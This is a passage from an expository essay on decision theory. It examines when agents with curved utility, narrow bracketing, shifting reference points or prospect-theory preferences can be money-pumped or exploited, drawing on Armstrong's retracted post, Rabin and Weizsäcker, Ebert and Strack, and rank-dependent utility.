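The people who developed Dutch book arguments knew that this is a problem for using prices to measure beliefs. Frank Ramsey, who sketched the argument in the 1920s, wrote that if we measured utility in money, "we should not use mathematical expectation" (quoted by Armendt). The post with Hedden's example acknowledges that the standard argument assumes the agent is risk-neutral and has utility linear in some quantity, and that both assumptions are unrealistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, David Christensen restricted his version to "simple agents", who value only money and value it linearly.

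The standard result in the other direction is also limited to fixed odds. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss at betting odds that obey the laws of probability. An agent with a curved u doesn't offer fixed odds, so its protection comes from the expected-utility proof instead. *Weird Things About Money* describes the "money" in both Dutch book and money-pump arguments as behaving very much like utility.

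A Dutch book shows that an agent's beliefs are incoherent only if the agent should have been willing to take the bets together. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* gives an example that doesn't involve curved utility. I may believe that a car is two years old, which is a reason to pay £5,000 for it, and also that it has done 200,000 miles, which is a reason to sell it for £500. If I bought the car because of the first belief and then sold it because of the second, I would lose £4,500. There is nothing wrong with having both beliefs, but it would be a mistake to consider only one at a time.

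### Armstrong's retracted post

People who know some mathematics can easily get this question wrong. In October 2009 Stuart Armstrong published a post on the forum LessWrong arguing that anyone who follows expected utility should expect to be money-pumped. He soon withdrew it, and because he had not kept a copy, he reconstructed the argument from memory in *Post retracted* (Armstrong 2009).

The argument concerned a contract, L, that pays £1 or £2 with equal probability. If your utility isn't linear in money, you generally won't value L at £1.50. Armstrong would then buy or sell large numbers of these contracts at your price. By the law of large numbers, each would be worth close to £1.50 to him, so he would be almost certain to profit.

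Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, replied that a consistent utility function is defined over total money, not changes in money, and that an agent with such a function can't be money-pumped. Armstrong at first disagreed, writing that he could keep selling L to an agent with convex utility until it ran out of cash, which was certain to happen eventually.

Armstrong's scheme for concave utility was more complicated. Contract A pays £1 on heads and contract B pays £1 on tails. A risk-averse agent would value each at less than 50p. Armstrong would therefore pay the agent a little under 50p for each of two options, which would let him take A and B for nothing if the agent ever owned them. He would then sell the agent both contracts for £1, a fair price because together they always pay £1, and use the options to take them back.

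A commenter called pengvado answered both parts. Armstrong would need an infinite bankroll to be certain of draining the convex agent. If his bankroll is finite, the agent has a tiny chance of winning all of it, and for a convex agent that chance makes the whole series of bets worth taking.

For the concave case, pengvado worked through an agent with £10 whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth. It buys A and B together for £1, which leaves its position unchanged. To sell A, it must end up with y pounds in cash, where y(y + 1) = 100. This makes y about 9.512, so it asks 51.2p for A. It then asks only 48.8p for B, so the two sales bring in £1 and return the agent to where it started. As with the heads and tails tickets, the price of the second item depends on whether the agent still has the first.

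Armstrong apologised and retracted the post. He explained that trying to prove Yudkowsky wrong had changed his mind. Wei Dai, another commenter, suspected the confusion was common and asked him to describe it, which is why we have the reconstruction.

In Armstrong's analysis, a risk-averse agent can sell him L only until it has none left. Each sale lowers the agent's average wealth but raises its utility by removing risk. A risk-loving agent will repeatedly buy L for more than £1.50. These purchases lower its median wealth but raise its expected utility because they give it a small chance of a very large sum.

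He writes that his main error was to reason like an investor instead of a utility maximiser. An investor who misprices an asset loses money to people who trade against the error, but someone with a curved u who values L at £1.40 isn't making an error. If many investors were trading L at £1.50, this person would also price it at £1.50, since they could always buy or sell at that price.

### The limit on average losses

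Armstrong's risk-loving agent loses on average, though not with certainty. How much can an agent lose on average if its utility function is convex in some regions but not everywhere?

The concave envelope û (the string stretched over the graph of u) gives an exact answer. Let W be the agent's final wealth after any finite number of trades, starting from a sure w. Then

u(w) ≤ E[u(W)] ≤ E[û(W)] ≤ û(E[W]).

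The first inequality holds because the agent never accepts a trade that lowers its expected utility. The other two hold for the same reasons as for fair gambles. Since û is increasing, the agent's expected final wealth is at least the level x at which û(x) = u(w).

At a wealth of 60, u is 100, and û(x) = 60 + 1.5(x − 20) reaches 100 when x is about 46.7. The trader can therefore take at most 13.3 from this agent on average.

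The trader can take that much with a single bet, by offering a one-in-three chance of 80 for 40. The agent ends with 100 one time in three and with 20 otherwise. Its expected utility is (180 + 2 × 60)/3 = 100, the same as if it declined, so it is just willing to accept. The ticket is worth 26.7 on average, which leaves the trader an expected gain of 13.3. This is more than the trader gets by charging the agent 8 for a fair coin flip, because the trader can now choose the odds.

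| Wealth now | Lowest possible expected wealth after trading | Largest average loss | Chance of ending at 100 in the worst acceptable bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 1/6 |
| 60 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 1/3 |
| 80 | 73.3 | 6.7 | 2/3 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

Below 20 and above 100, u and û are equal, so nobody can extract money on average from an agent whose wealth starts there and carries no risk. The trader therefore can't keep alternating gambles with insurance indefinitely. After the worst bet, the agent is at 20 or 100 and has no risk left to insure. To get it back to 60 and repeat the plan, the trader would have to give it money or offer it bets that are better than fair. An agent with a regular income is easier to exploit repeatedly, because each payday may put it back between 20 and 100.

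The figure of 13.3 also depends on the agent having only one trader. If others offer fair bets, the agent can reach an expected utility of 120 without this trader, so it will reject any deal that gives it less. Since û(x) = 120 only when x is 60, competition between traders would therefore reduce the average loss to zero.

The bound limits only the average loss, so the agent may still lose everything. But getting this agent to take a large chance of ruin is expensive for the trader. Suppose the trader wants it to stake all of its 60 on a prize that would leave it with 10,000. Since u(0) is 0, u(60) is 100 and u(10,000) is 5,130, the agent accepts only if its chance of winning is at least 100/5,130, or about 1.9%. At that chance, it ends up with nothing 98% of the time, but its expected wealth is about 195, so the trader loses about 135 on average.

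### When the prizes have no limit

That last calculation works out well for the agent because u rises slowly above 100. More generally, û exists only if some straight line stays above u at every level of wealth. If u gets steeper without limit, no such line exists, so there is no bound of this kind on what the agent will give up.

An agent with u = w² and a wealth of 100 has a utility of 10,000. A trader offers to swap everything the agent has for a 1-in-10,000 chance of 10,000. The gamble's expected utility is 10,000²/10,000 = 10,000, so the agent is just willing to accept, even though its expected wealth falls from 100 to 1. With a prize of M, the trader can reduce the chance of winning to 100²/M². The agent's expected wealth is then 100²/M, which approaches zero as M grows.

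If the trader can pay only a limited amount, the agent's final wealth has a ceiling M. Between zero wealth and M, the envelope is a straight line rising from 0 to M², so the bound applies again.

| Most the agent could end with | Chance of getting it in the worst acceptable bet | Expected wealth afterwards | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1/4 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1/100 | 10 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 1 | 99 |

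The seller's limited bankroll therefore does protect the agent, as pengvado pointed out, but less than it might seem. A seller with only 100 can take half of the agent's wealth on average, and one with 900 can take nine-tenths.

Having many customers also helps the trader. If 10,000 such agents each pay 100 for an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of winning 10,000, the trader collects a million and expects to pay out one prize. The trader loses money only if more than 100 of them win. This is close to the law-of-large-numbers profit that Armstrong had in mind, except that it comes from many agents. Each agent still has a chance of winning, so none faces a sure loss.

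The trader must play repeatedly to make a practically certain profit from a single agent. The agent with u = w² will accept a double-or-nothing bet with a one-in-four chance of winning every time it is offered. If it starts with 100, after seven rounds it has a 1-in-16,384 chance of having 12,800, and otherwise it has nothing. Its expected utility is 10,000 after every round. If play never ended, the agent would be ruined with probability 1, but the trader would need unlimited funds to keep offering to double the money.

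In *On the impossibility of protecting risk-takers*, Hinnosaar (2016) shows that a similar condition on utility at large payments determines whether a buyer's expected payment is limited. In the model, a seller who can't pay out cash prizes offers one object to at least two buyers. If a buyer's utility, as a function of how much they pay, stays below some downward-sloping straight line, their expected payment is less than the utility of getting the object for free divided by the steepness of that line. If extra payments eventually hardly matter to the buyer, no such line exists and expected payments can grow without limit. This happens, for example, when utility can't fall below some floor.

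The seller doesn't need a lottery. In Hinnosaar's auction, the highest bidder wins and pays either a huge fixed sum or nothing, depending on whether the second-highest bid passes a threshold. Each bidder faces a gamble because they don't know the other bids. Raising the sum makes the winner less likely to have to pay it, but for buyers of this kind the probability falls more slowly than the sum rises, so the expected payment increases.

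The agent in the worked example escapes this only because its wealth can't go below zero. If it could run up debts and regarded any debt as no worse than having nothing, then with wealth of 60 it would accept a gamble with a 5/9 chance of leaving it with 100 and a 4/9 chance of leaving it a million in debt. The gamble's expected utility, 5/9 × 180 = 100, equals the utility of 60. The agent's expected loss would be enormous on paper, but the trader couldn't collect the million. Hinnosaar accepts that buyers' budgets are the main limit on the seller's profits. His numerical example suggests that these profits can still be large, because the seller can earn more than the object is worth to anyone even when buyers have modest budgets and only a slight taste for risk.

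Prospect theory, a psychological model in which people value gains and losses relative to a reference point and give distorted weights to probabilities, has a similar problem. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012), in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences*, found that a firm can extract arbitrarily high expected values from such consumers under virtually all the versions in use. For any lottery, there is another that both the firm and the consumer prefer, so standard models of a market for lotteries have no equilibrium. This is hard to reconcile with real markets. It seems more likely that the formulas are wrong for extreme sums than that firms have overlooked unlimited profits.

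### Is it a mistake to accept such a bet?

The agent with u = w² gives up 100 for a chance of 10,000 that is worth 1 on average. This is not a money pump, although most people would call it exploitation. The agent didn't start with that chance but bought it, at a price that was just acceptable by its own standards. Gustafsson also notes that there is no special relationship between money and rationality, so someone who doesn't prefer having more money isn't irrational for freely losing it. The agent does prefer more money to less, but like anyone who buys insurance, it cares about something other than the average amount.

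Armstrong seems to have remained uneasy about bets like this. In *In conclusion* (Armstrong 2009), posted the month after the retraction, he gave the example of a research charity, the Singularity Institute. He estimated that the expected utility of its budget grew much faster than linearly with cash, but he would have been very disappointed if it had spent all its income on lottery tickets. He thought that money-pump considerations don't constrain how we treat extreme one-off bets, which we can't average out over many similar decisions.

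He is right that a money pump can't settle the matter, since neither a charity that bought the tickets nor one that refused them would be open to one. But his disappointment has a simpler explanation. A charity's usefulness may grow faster than its budget until it can hire a proper team, but it will eventually run out of good projects. Its utility then has a convex region and a flatter one above it, much like the worked example. Such a charity should turn down a ticket with a huge prize and terrible odds. If a bet looks crazy to us, that may be evidence that we have written down the wrong u.

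The question matters in practice because governments restrict gambling. Hinnosaar says the main economic reason is to protect people from their own poor decisions. If u correctly measures what is good for the agent, though, the case for protection depends on which bets the government bans. The worst bet that a monopolist can sell the agent at 60 leaves its expected utility at exactly 100, so banning that bet leaves the agent no worse off by its own standards and 13.3 richer on average. Banning fair bets would harm the agent, since the best of them is as good for it as 10 extra units of sure wealth.

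If people gamble because they misjudge the odds, their choices don't show that they have such a u, and a ban on fair bets might do them no harm. An experiment that Friedman and Sunder cite provides some evidence for this, since people moved towards risk neutrality when they could see the expected value of each bet. An agent with the worked example's u would have made the same choices whether or not it was shown the expected values.

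## What changes if the agent judges each bet separately?

An expected-utility maximiser that judges each trade by its effect on total wealth never accepts a series of trades that is certain to lose it money. In the worked example, the agent with a wealth of 60 liked each of the opposite coin bets X and Y alone, but refused to hold both. An agent with the same utility function u that compares each bet with a sure 60, ignoring the other bet, will accept both and lose 1 for certain.

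Economists call this habit narrow bracketing. The earlier proof doesn't work here because it relies on the chain u(w) ≤ E[u(W₁)] ≤ E[u(W₂)]. The second comparison in that chain must start from W₁, the wealth left after the first trade. A narrow bracketer starts from w again, so the two inequalities can't be chained.

The chain also breaks if the agent values gains and losses from a reference point that moves between trades. Each comparison then uses a different function, so the agent can end up worse off after a series of trades that each looked like an improvement.

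### Gains and losses instead of wealth

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave two groups versions of a well-known problem, which the magazine Financial Advisor reprints. The first group imagined receiving $1,000 and then chose between a further $500 for sure and an even chance of a further $1,000 or nothing. The second group imagined receiving $2,000 and then chose between losing $500 for sure and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In the first group 84% took the sure gain, and in the second 69% took the gamble.

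Both groups had the same choice in terms of final wealth, between being $1,500 richer for certain and an even chance of being $1,000 or $2,000 richer. If the groups were alike, no utility function u over total wealth explains both majorities, however many bends it has.

Prospect theory explains them with a value function v, defined on gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, propose that v is commonly S-shaped. It is concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains. Near the reference point, this is the opposite of Markowitz's curve. They add that the shape is not universal. A simple example is

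v(x) = √x for a gain of x, and v(−x) = −2√x for a loss of x.

The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which exaggerate small chances. The examples here use plain probabilities unless they mention weights.

The reference point need not be current wealth. Tversky and Kahneman describe someone at a racetrack who has lost $140 and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1 on the last race. The bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10 if the bettor measures from current wealth. If the bettor measures from the start of the day, it offers a chance to break even and a risk of being down $150 instead of $140. The S-shape makes the bet more tempting in the second case, and bets on long shots are in fact most popular in the last race of the day.

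Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, argue that caring about gains and losses doesn't violate the expected utility axioms, because the axioms don't specify what the prizes are. They were replying to Matthew Rabin, who had shown that if somebody has a concave u over total wealth and rejects an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Cox and Sadiraj point out that this doesn't follow if the prizes are changes in wealth.

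The axioms do allow an agent to judge each bet separately, but they then make the agent consistent only within each choice. The agent still ends up with the combined result of all its bets.

### A pair of choices that almost nobody would make together

Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students the following two decisions on one questionnaire and asked them to read both before answering. The percentages are the share of students who chose each option.

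| Decision | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | A: gain $240 (84%) | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing (16%) |
| (ii) | C: lose $750 (13%) | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing (87%) |

Most people (73%) chose A and D, and only 3% chose B and C. Yet A and D together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while B and C give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman gave another 86 people the choice in this combined form, all of them chose B and C.

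The square-root v leads to the same mistake. Under it, A is worth 15.5 and B is worth 7.9, while C is worth −54.8 and D is worth −47.4. An agent that applies v to each decision separately therefore picks A and D. If the agent applies v to the totals instead, it picks B and C, which together are worth −37.1, compared with −37.5 for A and D. The S-shape therefore causes the mistake only if the agent also judges the decisions separately.

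The original questions were hypothetical. Tversky and Kahneman repeated them with 126 people, using amounts one-fiftieth the size and playing the gambles for real money with one participant in ten. They also added a third decision with only positive outcomes, so that nobody would lose money overall. The share choosing A and D fell only to 60%.

Choosing A and D is dominated, but it is not quite a sure loss. If the two gambles are independent, someone who picks A and D may get lucky and do better than they would have with B and C. But their chances are worse at every level of wealth, so nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose A and D.

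### Which narrow bracketers are vulnerable?

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that this problem extends beyond S-shaped preferences. Any narrow bracketer whose preferences don't have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) will choose a dominated combination in some pair of simple, independent decisions.

The proof uses the risk premium, which is a lottery's average minus its certainty equivalent. Take a lottery L and add the same amount to all its prizes to get a shifted lottery L′. Suppose the agent's risk premium is larger for L′ than for L. Offer it these choices, where ε is a small sum:

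- L′, or its certainty equivalent plus ε for sure
- L, or its certainty equivalent minus ε for sure

The agent takes the sure amount in the first choice and the lottery in the second. Had it done the opposite, it would have had more money and the same risk, since L and L′ differ only by a constant. The extra money equals the difference between the two risk premiums, minus 2ε.

Judging each bet separately can leave the agent in the worked example, whose wealth is 60, with 23 less than it could have had. Let L be a fair coin flip to win or lose 40, and let L′ be an even chance of gaining 0 or 80. Judged alone, L is as good as a sure gain of 10, and L′ is as good as a sure gain of 25, so their risk premiums are −10 and 15. With ε = 1, a narrow bracketer takes a sure 26 instead of L′, and takes L instead of a sure 9. It ends up with 46 or 126, with equal chances. The options it rejected, L′ and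 the sure 9, would together have given it 69 or 149, also with equal chances, which is 23 more in each case.

If an agent with the same u had considered both decisions together, it would have taken both sure amounts and ended with a wealth of 95. Its expected utility would have been 170, compared with 139.5 for the narrow bracketer's combination.

The proof applies to any agent whose risk premium varies with a shift, even one whose u is concave everywhere, such as the square root of wealth. It doesn't assume expected utility, only that the agent can rank all lotteries, prefers more money to less, and has a certainty equivalent for each lottery. Switching between risk aversion and risk seeking makes the possible mistakes larger, because the premium varies more.

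CARA agents lose nothing by judging independent bets separately, because their attitude to one bet doesn't depend on the others they hold. With u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw), the expected value of exp(−α(X + Y)) is the expected value of exp(−αX) times that of exp(−αY) when X and Y are independent. The best choice of X is therefore the same whatever Y is.

This protection disappears if the gambles are correlated. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 values an even chance of 80 at about 32. If it brackets narrowly, it will take a sure 33 instead of a ticket that pays 80 on heads, and another 33 instead of a ticket that pays 80 on tails. It ends up with 66, even though the two tickets together would have paid 80 for certain. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that only risk-neutral narrow bracketers are safe when gambles are correlated, which is another form of de Finetti's Dutch book theorem.

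An agent doesn't have to bracket completely narrowly to make these mistakes. Rabin and Weizsäcker also consider someone who maximises

k·E[u(total gain)] + (1 − k)·(the sum of E[u(gain)] over the separate decisions),

where k is the weight on the whole picture. Even if k is very close to 1, there is a pair of independent decisions in which this agent chooses a dominated combination, unless u is CARA. The result guarantees only that such a pair exists, and the cost may be tiny.

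### How common is narrow bracketing?

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the original problem with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. They also surveyed the general US population using hypothetical stakes, and 1,292 people answered every question. The survey included three new pairs of decisions. In some versions, participants made a single choice among the four possible combinations.

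| Decisions | Dominated choices, presented separately | Dominated choices, presented as combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair, small real stakes (laboratory) | 28% | 0% |
| Original pair, small hypothetical stakes (laboratory) | 34% | not run |
| Original pair, large hypothetical stakes (laboratory) | 54% | not run |
| Original pair (survey) | 66% | 6% |
| New pair with a possible loss in both decisions, one also offering a gain (survey) | 50% | 29% |
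| New pair with no possible overall loss (survey) | 50% | not run |
| New pair with less regular amounts (survey) | 40% | 3% |

The contrast between the columns is the best evidence that bracketing is responsible. People who see the totals mostly avoid the dominated option, so they don't seem to want it. The exception is the pair where 29% still chose it. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this, and narrow bracketing can't explain it.

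Using a statistical model, they estimate that people made about 89% of the survey choices narrowly. The model assumes that everybody has the same preferences, which is clearly false, but another calculation avoids this assumption. It compares two groups who faced the same decisions, with different ones combined for each group. At most 33% of their choices could have come from people who considered everything together, whatever those people's tastes. People with better mathematical skills were not significantly less likely to bracket narrowly.

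The fitted value function was S-shaped, and far enough from CARA that a suitable pair of choices could cost a typical respondent about $183. However, Rabin and Weizsäcker designed the choices to produce mistakes, and they don't claim to know how often such pairs arise naturally or whether businesses can arrange them. The experiments that paid real money also used only small stakes. The experiments show that people would fall for these offers, but we don't know how much money people lose this way in practice.

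### A pump that moves the reference point

Now consider an agent that doesn't bracket narrowly but whose reference point moves. It uses the square-root v and owes 50, which it regards as a loss of 50. A trader offers to replace the debt with an even chance of owing nothing or owing 101. The agent values the debt at −2√50 = −14.1 and the gamble at half of −2√101, or −10.0, so it accepts, even though this raises its expected debt to 50.5.

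Suppose the agent gets used to its new position before the coin lands, so that its reference point becomes −50.5. This is not an odd assumption, since expected wealth is one of the usual choices of reference point. The gamble now looks like an even chance of gaining or losing 50.5, which has a value of

½·√50.5 − ½·2√50.5 = −3.55.

Paying 3 to be rid of it has a value of −2√3 = −3.46, so the agent pays. It now owes 53.5 for certain.

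| Position | Reference point | Value of keeping it | Value of the trader's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owes 50 for sure | 0 | −14.1 | −10.0 |
| Owes 0 or 101 | −50.5 | −3.55 | −3.46 |
| Owes 53.5 for sure | | | |

The agent has lost 3.5, and the loss didn't depend on a coin toss. A greedier trader could have started by offering an even chance of owing nothing or 196. The agent would have accepted that too, then paid 6 to escape it, and ended up owing 104.

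The trader's scheme works only because the reference point changes. If it had stayed at 0, the agent would have valued owing 53.5 at −14.6 and kept the gamble, which it valued at −10.0. With a fixed reference point, v is an increasing function of final wealth, so the earlier proof applies and the S-shape does not cause this kind of harm.

Foresight would also protect the agent. If it knew at the start that it would later pay to get out, it would see that it was really choosing between owing 50 and owing 53.5. The trader can't necessarily repeat the trick, because once the agent accepts a debt of 53.5 as normal, it no longer feels that it has a loss to win back and will turn down fair coin flips. The trader would first have to make the debt feel like a loss again.

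### Selling prospect theory's customers extreme bets

Even without moving the reference point, a seller can take large amounts on average from an agent with an S-shaped v. The seller can offer the agent with the square-root v a 90% chance of winning 400 and a 10% chance of losing 8,100. The bet has a value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 2 × 90 = 0, so the agent is just willing to accept it, but it loses 450 on average. Multiplying both amounts by 100 keeps the value at 0 but raises the average loss to 45,000, and larger multipliers raise the loss without limit.

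The convexity for losses makes this possible, because losing a few thousand more hardly hurts when the loss is already large. Azevedo and Gottlieb's result about unlimited profits holds for nearly all versions of prospect theory. In *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, Liu, Miller and Psomas similarly observe that when a seller has several items, a buyer who is only mildly optimistic about probabilities can find extreme lotteries attractive even if their expected value is arbitrarily negative.

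The seller can take only what the agent is able to pay. If the agent can lose at most L, the concave envelope of v gives the largest average loss, as in the worked example. For the square-root v without decision weights, this is about 5.6% of L. If the agent overweighted a small chance of a prize, the seller could take more, but never more than L.

### Gamblers who never stop

Ebert and Strack, in *Until the Bitter End*, found that under prospect theory, a naive agent that can gamble repeatedly never stops, even when the odds are against it. A naive agent is one that doesn't realise its plans will change.

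The cause is the overweighting of small chances. Let d₊(p) be the weight the agent gives to a gain with probability p, and d₋(q) the weight it gives to a loss with probability q. Let λ be the largest ratio, anywhere on the value function, of the slope just below a point to the slope just above it. For an S-shaped v whose only kink is at the reference point, λ measures how much more losses matter than gains. Ebert and Strack assume that λ is finite and that for some p,

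d₊(p) > λp/(1 − p + λp) and d₋(1 − p) < (1 − p)/(1 − p + λp).

Together, these conditions ensure that some small fair bet, with a chance p of a large gain and a small loss otherwise, is attractive. Commonly used versions of the theory meet them. (The square-root v breaks the rule about slopes because it is infinitely steep at zero, but Ebert and Strack obtain similar results for functions of that kind.)

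With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a 5% chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.132, a 95% chance of a loss has a weight of about 0.85, and the loss-aversion coefficient λ is 2.25. An agent is offered a 5% chance of winning 15 and a 95% chance of losing 1, in units small enough that the value function v is almost straight on each side of zero. The gain contributes 0.132 × 15 = 1.98, and the loss subtracts 2.25 × 0.85 = 1.91. The total is positive, so the agent accepts the bet, though it loses 0.2 on average.

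In a casino that offers many small bets, an agent can create this long shot by planning to leave if it falls slightly behind and to carry on if it gets ahead. When it falls behind, a new plan of the same sort looks better than leaving. Ebert and Strack show that such a plan exists at any wealth and with any reference point. If the odds are unfavourable, their gambler almost surely goes bankrupt.

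Convex utility alone doesn't have this effect. Ebert and Strack show that an expected-utility maximiser will stop gambling when the odds are bad enough and the swings small enough, at any level of wealth where some exponential function is at least as convex as u. The exception is a point where u kinks upward, such as 60 in the worked example. Even there, if the bets are fair, the agent gambles only until it has 20 or 100 and then stops, as it planned to.

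The theorem assumes decision weights that are strong relative to loss aversion, an agent that doesn't foresee its own changes of plan, and a wide enough choice of small, skewed bets. The result may not hold if any of these assumptions is relaxed. In an earlier model by Nicholas Barberis, with at most five even-odds bets, naive gamblers typically plan to leave when they are losing, but end up staying when they lose and leaving when they win. Some of them therefore do stop gambling, though not as they planned.

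Ebert and Strack treat their result as an objection to the theory, because real gamblers do stop. The result also depends on estimates that may not be very reliable. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, complain that much of the literature estimates only some of the theory's parameters or borrows them from earlier studies.

### What if people just enjoy gambling?

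Someone might buy both insurance and lottery tickets because they enjoy gambling, not because of how they value money. Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004) tried to model this in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*. Their agent evaluates risky gambles by expected utility with one function, u, and sure outcomes with a different function, s. The difference between u and s represents the pleasure or displeasure of facing any risk at all.

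An agent that values gambles by their expected u and sure outcomes by s violates stochastic dominance unless u and s can be the same function. Suppose a gamble gives x with probability 1 − p and something better otherwise. The gamble dominates a sure x, so its expected utility should be higher than s(x). As p shrinks to zero, that expected utility approaches u(x), so s(x) can't be greater than u(x). The same argument with something worse than x shows that s(x) can't be less than u(x). The only possible exceptions are the best and worst outcomes, and setting s equal to u there changes no choice.

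Diecidue and colleagues give the example of people who bet the same stake on odd and on even at roulette. The two bets cancel out unless the ball lands on zero, when both lose. If s(x) = x and u(x) = x + 1, betting X on each has an expected utility of 1 − 2X/37. This is positive for any X below 18.5, so the agent prefers the bets to doing nothing, although together they can never make money.

The agent might notice such an obvious mistake and refuse the dominated option, but its preferences may then violate transitivity. It might prefer a sure x to a gamble Q, and Q to a gamble P, but choose P over x because P is plainly better in every case. Those preferences form a cycle, like the professor's preferences between academic posts.

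But it isn't clear that the roulette player is making a mistake. The theorem counts only the money, and somebody who loses a small amount on average may find the evening's entertainment worth the money. Diecidue and colleagues accept that their model can be reasonable when the gap between u and s represents a real burden, such as having to sign a contract before taking a gamble. If the enjoyment is equally real, it belongs in the description of the outcome, and then staying at home no longer dominates the bet.

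## What if the curvature is in the probabilities rather than the outcomes?

If an agent that maximises expected utility finds two lotteries equally good, it finds a coin flip between them just as good, whatever the shape of its utility function u. Agents that violate the independence axiom may like or dislike the coin flip, because their preference functional V is nonlinear in the probabilities. Some of these agents will accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss, even if they judge every trade by its effect on everything they hold and value every pound equally.

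### Which bends matter

Suppose each lottery gives an agent a prize with probability p and nothing otherwise. Ranking these lotteries by V(p) = p² leads to the same choices as ranking them by V(p) = p, since both put a higher chance of the prize above a lower one, so we can't infer anything about what the agent wants from the bend in p².

Now consider a parent with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. If p is the chance that the older child gets it, the parent might have

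V(p) = 0.8 + 0.8p(1 − p).

This is 0.8 when either child is certain to get the treat and 1 when the chances are even. Replacing V with its square or its logarithm would change the numbers but not remove the hump, because an even chance would still have the highest value.

Economists therefore describe this kind of curvature by comparing mixtures with their parts. Preferences are quasi-concave if a mixture of two lotteries is never worse than both of them, and quasi-convex if it is never better than both. For lotteries F and G and any probability a, these conditions are

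V(aF + (1 − a)G) ≥ min(V(F), V(G)) and V(aF + (1 − a)G) ≤ max(V(F), V(G)).

Both conditions depend only on the order in which V ranks lotteries. Expected-utility preferences satisfy both. The parent's preferences are quasi-concave but not quasi-convex.

A hump like the parent's is impossible if the outcomes are two amounts of money and the agent prefers more, because a mixture of 0 and 1,000 is always better than a sure 0 and worse than a sure 1,000. We need at least three amounts to see whether an agent likes mixing lotteries over money.

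### The Allais choices in a triangle

A lottery over 0, 1,000 and 1,200 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with the probability of 0 on the horizontal axis and the probability of 1,200 on the vertical axis. The remaining probability goes to 1,000, so a sure 1,000 is the bottom left corner. Lotteries get better upwards and to the left. A mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between them.

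An expected-utility maximiser's indifference curves in this triangle are parallel straight lines with slope

(u(1000) − u(0)) / (u(1200) − u(1000)).

Changing the curvature of u makes all the indifference lines steeper or flatter together, which isn't enough to explain the usual choices in Allais's problem.

| Option | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| C (1,000 for sure) | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.19 |
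| A (20% chance of 1,000) | 0.80 | 0 |
| B (19% chance of 1,200) | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The steps from A to B and from C to D are the same, 0.01 to the right and 0.19 up, which is a slope of 19. Someone who prefers C to D and B to A must have indifference curves that are steeper than 19 on the left of the triangle and flatter than 19 on the right, so the curves cannot be parallel lines.

Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, replaced independence with a weaker axiom, betweenness, which says that if an agent is indifferent between two lotteries, any mixture of them is equally good. Preferences that satisfy betweenness are both quasi-concave and quasi-convex, so their indifference curves are still straight lines, though they need not be parallel.

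For example, suppose an agent multiplies the chance of getting nothing by five, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and then averages the amounts of money. It values A at 47.6 and B at 53.8, so it picks B. It values C at 1,000 and D at 988.5, so it picks C. This agent makes the Allais choices without liking or disliking mixtures.

Dekel had practical reasons for wanting both properties. Game theory often relies on players who randomise between strategies, but a player with strictly quasi-convex preferences prefers some strategy in the mixture to the mixture itself. However, quasi-convexity protects an agent from one kind of exploitation.

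### Cautious, hopeful and both

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility belongs to a family that economists call rank-dependent utility. In these theories, the weight of an outcome x depends on where it ranks in the lottery. It equals

r(chance of x or better) − r(chance of better than x),

where r is the risk function. Suppose three agents value money linearly, so that u(x) = x, and differ only in r. The table shows what they would pay for an even chance of 1,000. It also shows how they value a coin toss between that gamble and the sure amount they find equally good.

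| Agent | Risk function | Value of an even chance of 1,000 | Value of a coin toss between that gamble and its sure equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | r(q) = q² | 250 | 187.5 |
| Neutral | r(q) = q | 500 | 500 |
| Hopeful | r(q) = 2q − q² | 750 | 812.5 |

For the cautious agent, the coin toss gives a 25% chance of 1,000, a 50% chance of 250 and a 25% chance of nothing. The agent values this mixture at 0.75² × 250 + 0.25² × 750 = 187.5, so it would rather have either part alone. The hopeful agent would rather have the mixture than either part.

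This holds for any u that increases with money. Rank-dependent utility multiplies each increase in u by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least the amount of money that yields that increase. Mixing two lotteries averages these chances. If r is convex, r of an average is at most the average of the r's, so V of the mixture is at most the average of the two V's, and preferences are quasi-convex. If r is concave, the inequality reverses and preferences are quasi-concave.

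Many fitted risk functions have an inverse S-shape. They rise steeply near 0, slowly in the middle and steeply again near 1, so they are neither convex nor concave throughout. Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, describe the pattern as insufficient sensitivity to different degrees of uncertainty, with too much weight on unlikely events and too little on likely ones.

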